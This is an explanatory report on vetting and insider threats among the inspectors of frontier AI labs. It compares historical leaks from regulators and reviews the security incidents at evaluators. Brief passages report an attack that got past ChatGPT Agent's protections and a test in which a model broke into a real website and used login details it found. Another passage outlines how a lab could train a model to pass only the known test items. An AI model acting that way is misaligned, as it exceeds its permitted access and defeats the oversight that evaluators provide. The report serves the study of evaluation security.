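# Vetting and insider threats among the inspectors of frontier AI labs

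## Who inspects frontier AI labs, and what harm could an inspector do?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Inspectors, meaning people from outside a company or state who check it, now test the labs' models for dangerous abilities and review the labs' safety practices. To do this, they must see things the labs keep secret, which they could then steal, lose or give away. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the risk that a person with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or not. One customary defence is vetting, which means checking a person's history, finances, ties and conduct before access begins and sometimes afterwards. Nuclear agencies and bank supervisors have dealt with insider threats for decades. The problem is new to inspectors of AI labs, and most of those who now have a desk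 inside a lab got it in the last months of 2026.

### The inspectorates

Several governments run inspectorates. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States has a centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now called CAISSI. Both test models by agreement with the labs. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the American centre found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online, and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. UK AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May 2025, using tools that OpenAI does not release to the public.

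The United States also inspects AI models through its intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before the models' first release to "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the government has published no criteria for becoming such a partner. Because the test is classified, the people who run it need a security clearance, which is a government's formal decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information.

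The European Union's inspectorate is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Signatories to the EU's code of practice also promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models.

Private organisations do much of the remaining work as evaluators, meaning that they inspect AI models by agreement with the lab. METR, a nonprofit, assesses what models can do and whether they might escape their developers' control. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Transluce, also a nonprofit, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation. More specialised firms include Irregular, which tests models' cyberattack skills, and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models.

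The same few organisations inspect several labs, so one inspector can hold confidential material from direct competitors at the same time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI.

### The White House accord

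Demand for inspectors is about to grow. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The White House now lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in xAI's place. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

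It contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each signatory is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

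The published commitments also leave open who may be an auditor and whether anyone must vet the people the auditor sends. Under the White House statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The statement specifies no qualifications. Either a nonprofit research group or a large consultancy would fit this wording, and Anthropic already works with one of each, METR and Accenture. With less than four weeks before the deadline, the labs will probably turn to organisations they already know. OpenAI has presented its existing agreements with four evaluators as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

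### From a few days of queries to a desk in the building

Until recently, outside evaluators often got the finished model only shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

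Charnock and colleagues start from what an evaluator can do with the model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends it questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works towards an answer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access allows full inspection, so the evaluator can read the network's internal activity as it computes and can retrain the model to see what it is capable of. They then combine these types of access with how much information the lab shares, on matters such as training data and internal test results, to arrive at three levels.

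| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the test results |

Higher levels of access help evaluators find what shallow tests miss. An evaluator who can only ask a model questions may conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability when it merely failed to show it. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that each increase in access gives the evaluator more to leak and more opportunity to tamper with the model or steal it. They believe that technical and legal safeguards can contain the risk.

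Events in the summer of 2026 pushed the labs to offer inspectors deeper access. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo Research argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that month.

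In October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators more access to internal material. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it will show the material to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This was a large change even for METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single internal document. METR published the review on 20 October, but the reviewers had taken on the work before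 Anthropic announced the new arrangement.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced four agreements, each with its own scope. Much of the work concerns alignment, or whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. Several evaluators get checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
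|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Places for six staff for four months; released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Answers from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
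| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only; raw chains of thought, selected tests |

This is much less access than an employee gets. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Apollo Research's staff may talk freely only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance, and they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that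 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The narrow scope looks better for security than for oversight, because evaluators cannot leak company messages that they cannot read. The company under inspection also does some vetting. OpenAI reserves the right to approve each Transluce employee and to screen for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

### What an inspector may hold, and who would want it

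The most valuable thing an inspector could steal is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines without paying the developer, and can remove its safeguards. Foreign intelligence services, rival labs and well-funded criminals would all have a use for them.

Most inspectors cannot access model weights. Transluce queries models and reads their output on devices that OpenAI supplies. METR prompts OpenAI's checkpoints and collects the answers. UK AISI and Irregular have run OpenAI's models as agents in simulated networks, which requires a connection to the model but not a copy of it. Among OpenAI's four, Goodfire comes closest to the weights because it studies model internals. But a lab can let an evaluator run white-box tools through a controlled interface without giving access to the weights, as Charnock and colleagues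 point out. Apollo Research receives checkpoints for testing, and although a checkpoint is a set of weights, testing one does not require taking it out of the building. The access of METR's six staff at Anthropic is the least clear. EconoTimes mentions equipment, workspace and internal tools, but not weights. If their access resembles that of Anthropic's risk teams, what they can reach depends on how tightly Anthropic restricts its own employees.

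An inspector can do damage with an unreleased model without stealing its weights. Testers often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving such versions to outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety. Access to one would be valuable to a hacker, and Charnock and colleagues raise the case of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack.

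A known weakness is valuable until the lab fixes it. Until OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent, a few American officials had a working attack on it.

Evaluation details are the test questions, test plans, pass marks and findings that lose their value or do harm if they leak. The lab under inspection may be the most interested buyer. If it knew the questions, it could train its model to pass, and the result would be no evidence of whether the model is safe.

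Competitors have the most interest in a lab's trade secrets. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR's staff had already seen that evidence. An evaluator who works at several labs may also pick up know-how at one and pass it on at the next without noticing. Google, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, so a trader could profit from an unpublished bad finding about one of them.

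Attackers have already begun to target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. These attackers were outsiders, but outsiders who fail to break in have a reason to seek an insider's help.

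### Five kinds of insider

The thief or spy takes things deliberately, for money or for a government. For example, an evaluator could sell a criminal group the login to a model without safeguards, or a spy could join an evaluation company to learn how a lab trains its models.

A coerced insider acts unwillingly. A security service might threaten to harm an evaluator's relatives back home unless the evaluator hands over the next set of test results before publication. Debts or an embarrassing secret can also be used to coerce someone.

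Careless insiders mean no harm, and there are real examples of the harm they can do. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a hacking exercise that Irregular ran in the summer of 2026. Irregular's testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly, which gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, then found login details and used them to operate it. Background checks on Irregular's staff would not have revealed the setup mistake.

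The captured insider drifts towards the interests or outlook of the company under inspection, and can do harm without leaking anything, by leaving out findings. METR has been unusually open about this pressure. In its report on the four labs, it wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, that this affected some of its judgement calls, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and an editor might cut such claims for good reasons. Capture is hard to detect because each omission has a respectable explanation. Gyges (2026) is less forgiving in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointing to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees.

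The last kind discloses information for reasons of conscience. Suppose an evaluator finds that a lab is about to release a model that failed a safety test. The lab removes the finding from the public report, and the evaluator gives it to a newspaper. The disclosure breaks a promise of confidentiality and may make every lab warier of letting inspectors in, but it may also make the public safer. An inspectorate with safeguards designed only against theft will treat this evaluator as a thief.

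## How have inspectorates' secrets leaked?

The best-documented leaks come from American finance, where regulators and courts published the details. In the two most detailed cases, inspectors passed secrets to friends and former colleagues who had gone to work for the industry. Some of those involved wanted to do well in a new job, and one was angry about a missed promotion. Spies played little part in these finance leaks.

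### KPMG and the audit regulator's lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. It checks only some of each firm's audits, keeps its selections secret until it notifies the firm, and does not disclose how it makes them. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits (46 per cent) by KPMG, one of the largest firms, up from 34 per cent the year before. These figures, and most of what is known about the leak, come from the *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. KPMG admitted the facts in the order.

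To improve its inspection results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. In April 2015, shortly before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied confidential files to his office computer, and on his last day he moved them to a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB would inspect that year, its criteria for choosing them and what its inspectors would focus on. At lunch on Sweet's first day at KPMG, a senior partner, David Middendorf, asked him whether the PCAOB planned to inspect a certain bank client. According to Sweet's testimony, Middendorf told him the next day to remember who paid him. Sweet gave KPMG the list of planned inspections within days.

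The leaked list came too late to be much use. KPMG had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits on it, so the partners mainly used it to prepare staff for the inspectors' questions.

The 2016 list was better timed. By then Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder had also moved from the PCAOB to KPMG. Before leaving, she had sent him confidential material. Her friend Jeffrey Wada still worked at the PCAOB. In March 2016 Wada learned that he had missed a promotion, and told a colleague that the PCAOB had "screwed" him. Later that month he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

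KPMG had already issued its reports on those companies, but professional standards allowed it 45 days to finish assembling each file, and that period had not ended. Middendorf and his colleagues had staff review the papers for seven banks on the list again and suggest changes. As cover, one partner told the audit teams that this was ordinary work on all 35 banks in an internal programme.

The PCAOB's inspectors did not criticize how KPMG had checked the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where its audits had been weak for years. They also singled out two of the audits that Sweet had gone over as so successful that the PCAOB wanted to study why. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements, and six had deficiencies in their treatment of bad loans.

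In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 companies. Their audits were still under way, which left far more room for changes. When Sweet questioned what to do with the list, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use". The leaks had gone on for almost two years when a partner whom Sweet had warned about a coming inspection suspected where the warning had come from. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

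KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicitly using PCAOB data and for cheating by its auditors on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The firm now locks its electronic files within two business days. Its former head of audit paid $100,000 for failing to stop the scheme to use the data, and the PCAOB tightened its data security and set up an internal tip line, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024).

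### Why advance knowledge spoils a test

Inspectors check a sample to learn about the work they don't check. Suppose 200 of a firm's 500 audits, or 40 per cent, are flawed. An inspector who picks 50 at random should find about 20 flawed ones and can infer that the rest are much the same. If the firm learns which 50 were picked and fixes them first, the inspector finds no flaws and has good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the rest are sound. About 180 audits are still flawed, so the overall share has fallen only to 36 per cent.

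The PCAOB selects audits by its own criteria rather than at random, so the calculation is only approximate. Ten replacement audits of different banks are also too few to measure how much the leak had hidden. But six of the ten failed in an area where the inspectors had just given KPMG a clean result, which is hard to explain without the leak.

The selection criteria may have been more valuable than any one list. A list is useful only until that year's inspections end, but someone who knows how the regulator chooses can predict the next list. KPMG had hired a consultant to make such predictions, and Sweet helped the consultant using what he had taken from the PCAOB.

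### Goldman Sachs and the New York Fed

The second case concerns the results of inspections more than the plans for them. In July 2014 Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), an administrative judge's account, says he had been lead examiner for a bank it identifies only as Bank A. Bank A was considering a merger and was a key client of Joseph Jiampietro, the managing director who oversaw Bansal's work at Goldman. The New York Fed's ethics office had told Bansal in writing to keep off Bank A until February 2015. Goldman had him work on it anyway, according to the New York State regulator quoted in *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in ‘revolving-door’ case*. Goldman's outside lawyers had read the restriction as covering only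 direct dealings with the bank.

On 18 August Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of an unpublished Federal Reserve framework for examining how banks manage risk. He called it highly confidential and asked Jiampietro not to distribute it, and Jiampietro agreed. Three days later, Goldman gave a presentation to another bank that included passages copied or paraphrased from the framework.

Supervisors also give each bank a confidential rating that includes a grade for its management, and a poor grade could hinder Bank A's merger. On 23 September Bansal had dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed. Afterwards he emailed Jiampietro that the management grade would not go up. The supervisors were due to tell the bank this the next day. The two men spoke by phone from 10.40 to 10.50 that night. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer, and they talked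 for an hour. Jiampietro denied passing on the rating, but the judge did not find his denial credible.

Goldman discovered the leak on 26 September, when Bansal circulated another confidential New York Fed document during an internal conference call. Goldman's legal and compliance departments began asking questions and learned that Jiampietro had a large pile of papers on his desk from Bansal, including examination reports. Goldman dismissed both men a week later. As at KPMG, the firm that received the confidential information raised the alarm.

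Bansal's source, Jason Gross, still worked at the New York Fed. Gross had given him 35 documents on about 20 occasions, according to Wealth Professional's *Two years’ probation after man’s reputation was “trashed on the internet”*. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft, and the Federal Reserve Board (2015) barred Bansal from banking for life. AP's *Ex-Goldman Sachs worker gets no prison time in NY theft case* reports that Bansal also got 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. The judge who sentenced him thought the documents were largely innocuous.

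Goldman paid far more than the individuals did, with $50 million going to New York State and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve Board (2016), which found that the firm had used confidential information to win business. Jiampietro fought his case until April 2022, when he accepted a permanent ban imposed by the Federal Reserve Board (2022).

### The IAEA's questions in Iranian hands

Much less is public about how secrets of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, reached Iran. The agency raised the matter with its board on 31 May 2025 in its report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards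 Report* (2025). They included questions that inspectors planned to ask in upcoming inspections. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna replied to the agency's report with a formal note.

Leaks from inspectorates are probably an old problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2022 that Iranian officials had passed secret IAEA records among themselves between 2004 and 2006 and used them to prepare cover stories. The newspaper drew on files that Israeli agents had taken from an archive in Tehran.

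A list of questions is useful to an inspected state even if the state never learns the date of the visit. A question about a particular workshop reveals that the agency suspects something there, and perhaps that somebody has talked. The state can then clean the site, move equipment and make sure its officials all give the same answer. The institute accuses Iran of giving false explanations and cleaning sites, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the documents helped.

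No public account explains how the documents left the agency. An employee may have handed them over, or someone may have broken into a computer or a hotel room. An inspectorate that doesn't know how it lost its papers can't tell what to fix.

### Can anyone steal a regulator's secrets?

American prosecutors convicted all six people they charged in the KPMG affair, but later lost all six convictions because of a dispute over whether a regulator's plans are "property".

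An employee of the agency that runs the American public health insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid told David Blaszczak, a former colleague turned consultant, about upcoming changes to what the schemes would pay for treatments. Blaszczak told hedge funds, which bet against the companies that stood to lose. A jury convicted him and three others of offences that included wire fraud and the conversion, or wrongful taking, of government property. The wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain "money or property", and the conversion law covers money or a "thing of value".

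While they were appealing, the Supreme Court decided *Kelly v. United States* (2020). Officials in New Jersey had closed lanes leading to a busy bridge to punish a mayor who would not endorse the governor. The court ruled that this was not federal fraud, because the officials had changed a regulatory decision and had not set out to obtain property.

After *Kelly*, the Justice Department changed its mind about Blaszczak. It now argued that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value in the government's own hands, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022). The agency did not sell its plans for payment rates, even if a hedge fund could profit from them. In December 2022 the appeals court agreed that the information was neither "property" nor a "thing of value", as Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Opines on Scope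 of Supreme Court's Kelly Precedent* explains. One of the three judges dissented. In 2019 the same court had reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that the agency had an economic interest in its plans because it spent time and money keeping them secret. That reasoning is a sensible description of how a leak harms an inspectorate, but the Justice Department no longer thought it was enough.

The KPMG fraud convictions could not stand after *Blaszczak*. Prosecutors conceded that the PCAOB's inspection lists had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power", according to Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. On 5 December 2023 the appeals court sent the cases of Middendorf and Wada back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Sweet and two KPMG partners had their guilty pleas undone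 on similar grounds. The United States had already deported one of the partners, David Britt, to Australia when he won his case. Holder was the last to have her convictions thrown out, in March 2024. She had also admitted conspiring to defraud the SEC, a charge that *Blaszczak* did not affect. The judge dismissed that charge too, because keeping it would have left her worse off than her co-defendants for having pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

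Leakers can still be punished. Most of the six lost or gave up their accounting licences, and the SEC barred them all from practising before it. Prosecutors can charge a conspiracy to defraud the United States, or false statements to investigators, and separate laws protect classified information. But Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to theft in 2015, seven years before *Blaszczak*, and prosecutors in New York would probably find that charge harder to bring today.

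For AI, the gap matters most for test plans. Model weights are a company's property and have an obvious market value, whoever copies them. An unclassified list of the questions a government centre will put to a model looks much more like the PCAOB's list. The position of a private evaluator such as METR is unclear. In 1987, the Supreme Court accepted in *Carpenter v. United States* that a newspaper's unpublished business information was its property. But the PCAOB is also formally a private nonprofit corporation, and the KPMG convictions were still overturned.

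### The Federal Reserve adviser

The details of leaks to foreign states rarely become fully public. UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq in the 1990s also served American intelligence, but that case is more about governments using an inspectorate than about one disloyal employee. The closest recent case involving an individual is that of John Rogers, an economist at the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. He was not a bank examiner, but the Board supervises banks as well as setting interest rates.

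Rogers was a senior adviser at the Federal Reserve from 2010 to 2021. In 2017, he met Hummin Lee, a Chinese intelligence operative, at a conference in China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced*. Over the following years he met Lee and others in Chinese hotel rooms, supposedly to teach classes, and gave them information Lee had requested. He printed restricted papers to take on a trip, and removed the classification markings from others before emailing them to his personal account. Knowing an interest rate decision in advance could be worth a great deal to China, which holds hundreds of billions of dollars in US government debt. Rogers got university posts and money. A Chinese university paid him about $450,000 in 2023 for part-time teaching, according to the Justice Department's earlier *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal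 Reserve Indicted*.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general interviewed the adviser in February 2020 and asked whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Board. He said, "Never." In February 2026 a jury convicted him of making false statements over that answer but acquitted him of conspiring to steal the information for China, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). In July a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison and a year of supervised release; prosecutors had asked for 60 months in prison. The Justice Department's announcement of the sentence describes him as having fed secrets to Chinese spies for years and omits the acquittal, so its account warrants some caution.

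The dates are discouraging, whatever the jury decided about the conspiracy. Almost three years passed between the first meeting with Lee and the interview, and another five passed before the arrest.

### How test questions reach AI models

The best-known dispute over an AI test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch kept nearly all of them secret so that nobody could train a model on them. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

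In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the FrontierMath problems and their solutions. The contract had stopped Epoch from revealing the partnership earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material. Epoch then arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems to check whether models did worse on those.

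Strictly speaking, nothing had leaked, because OpenAI had commissioned the problems and owned them. No one has shown that it trained on them. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems in its own test. Outsiders could not tell that OpenAI had access to the problems, and a reader of the December announcement would have assumed that the lab had never seen them.

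A model can also learn test questions without anyone intending it. Developers train models on web text, including published tests and the answers that people post in papers, forums and code collections. Some test writers put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers can filter the files out of the training data. This works only if the developer looks for the string and everyone who reposts the questions copies it too.

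Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by replacing the test, much as the PCAOB had done. They wrote more than a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular public set. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were better at reproducing the old questions. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

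Using secret tests can also reveal them. An evaluator who questions a model on the lab's own servers sends the lab every question. Some labs offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what a customer sends, but the evaluator has to trust them to honour it. A lab that did keep the questions could, like KPMG with its seven banks, fix only what it knew would be checked. It could train the model to refuse the specific dangerous requests on the evaluator's list and leave it willing to answer similar ones.

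### Attacks from outside

Some people try to steal an inspectorate's secrets without an insider. On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They hired a car, filled the boot with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks and parked at a hotel next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with their antenna pointed at the building. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught them on 13 April and put them on a plane home.

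The OPCW had just examined the nerve agent used on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and was about to investigate an attack at Douma in Syria. Its own inspectors later disclosed internal documents about the Douma case. The Russian officers also had train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez analysed samples for the OPCW. An inspectorate's secrets can therefore also leak through its contractors. The Dutch government published the evidence that October, and the United States charged the four men along with three other GRU officers. Russia called the trip routine, and the only penalty the four men suffered was expulsion.

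In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, the code that lets a program use a company's models. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using software written by AI. The researcher had put the software behind a login page, but a flaw silently disabled the login and left the server open to anyone for several days. The attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, which the company had given METR for free.

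METR took so long to notice partly because it is used to enormous volumes of queries and strange error messages when testing unreleased models. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill arrived and no spending limit applied. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and the key worked only with public models. A similar mistake by a colleague with access to unreleased models could have been far more serious.

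In May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to advanced models. They tried stolen passwords, sent fraudulent messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. During the same period, a tool METR had put online for reading test records had a bug that let outsiders query unpublished data. Its database should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had also probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug and considers it highly unlikely that they reached the sensitive records. It has since hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems.

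In both incidents METR's own staff had left the opening. Neither involved any disloyalty, and a background check would have found nothing.

### Has an AI inspector leaked model weights?

There seems to be no public case of an AI inspector leaking model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because few inspectors have ever been able to reach weights, and most of those with desks inside the labs have been there for only weeks. A careful thief might also go unnoticed for longer than the person who took METR's key.

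The known culprits in thefts from AI companies are employees. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China. OpenAI has also dismissed staff over alleged leaks, though not leaks of model weights.

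Model weights have leaked through outsiders who had permission to hold them. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was on a public message board. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Neither leaker was an inspector, but both companies had let copies of the weights leave their own machines and then had to rely on everyone with access not to leak them.

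## What can vetting detect, and what does it miss?

A background check would probably have cleared most of the people behind the leaks in American finance. Nothing on the public record suggests that Brian Sweet or Jeffrey Wada had stolen anything before they joined the audit regulator, and Wada's grievance came from missing a promotion while he worked there. Vetting mainly searches a person's past, so it is good at catching applicants who already have something to hide but bad at catching people who change after they get the job.

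### What the investigators look at

Americans who need a security clearance begin with Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages. They list their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests, in many cases for the past seven or ten years. Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a top-secret clearance, they also interview the applicant, colleagues, neighbours and often a former spouse. An official then weighs the findings against 13 published guidelines on matters such as finances, foreign influence and drinking. The guidelines set no pass mark, and hiding a small debt may hurt an applicant more than honestly explaining a large one.

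The questions about debts and relatives abroad suit the thief and the person open to coercion. They help much less with carelessness or capture.

Britain uses a ladder of checks, each adding to the one below.

| British level | What it adds | Usual residence in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
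| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Security questionnaire, full criminal record, MI5 records | 3 years |
| Security Check (SC), for regular access to secret material | Credit and financial history | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV), for regular access to top-secret material | Full review of finances, long interview, interviews with referees | 10 years |

The United States used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances every five years and people with secret clearances every ten. It now relies mostly on continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, credit and other records for new entries about them and an analyst follows up the alerts. A security office can learn of an arrest within days instead of years. The British equivalent, called aftercare, depends more on managers and on clearance holders themselves, who must report changes such as a new partner.

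The average top-secret clearance case in the United States took roughly eight months in late 2024. Britain's vetting agency has aimed to finish most Security Check (SC) cases within 25 days and most Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days, but has missed these targets for long stretches.

American and British vetting differ more in their nationality rules than in their checks. Under Executive Order 12968, only American citizens can hold a full clearance. Agencies may give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a particular purpose, but only to information that the government could release to that person's country, and only if investigators can check the person's previous ten years. Britain does not generally bar foreigners from SC clearance, although it reserves some posts for its own nationals. Long residence in Britain matters because officials can't easily check records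 overseas.

UK AISI's hiring rules are fairly relaxed by the standards of a security agency. According to its 2025 job notices, it required BPSS before appointment, strongly preferred people eligible for CTC, and required further vetting for some roles. It also encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet the usual civil service nationality rules. CAISI follows the general rules for American civil servants. Most permanent federal posts go to citizens, every recruit undergoes some background investigation, and those who need classified information must also hold a clearance.

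A government body has to sponsor private evaluators for a security clearance, and it will do so only if they need classified information for its work. An evaluator who sees a lab's most sensitive secrets may therefore have had only a commercial check of criminal records and references.

Government vetting sometimes catches a spy before he sees any secrets. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, about $70,000 while he tried to join the State Department and then the CIA. He concealed his meetings with them and the money when he applied to the CIA, but investigators found out, and in 2011 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

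### Why most alarms are false

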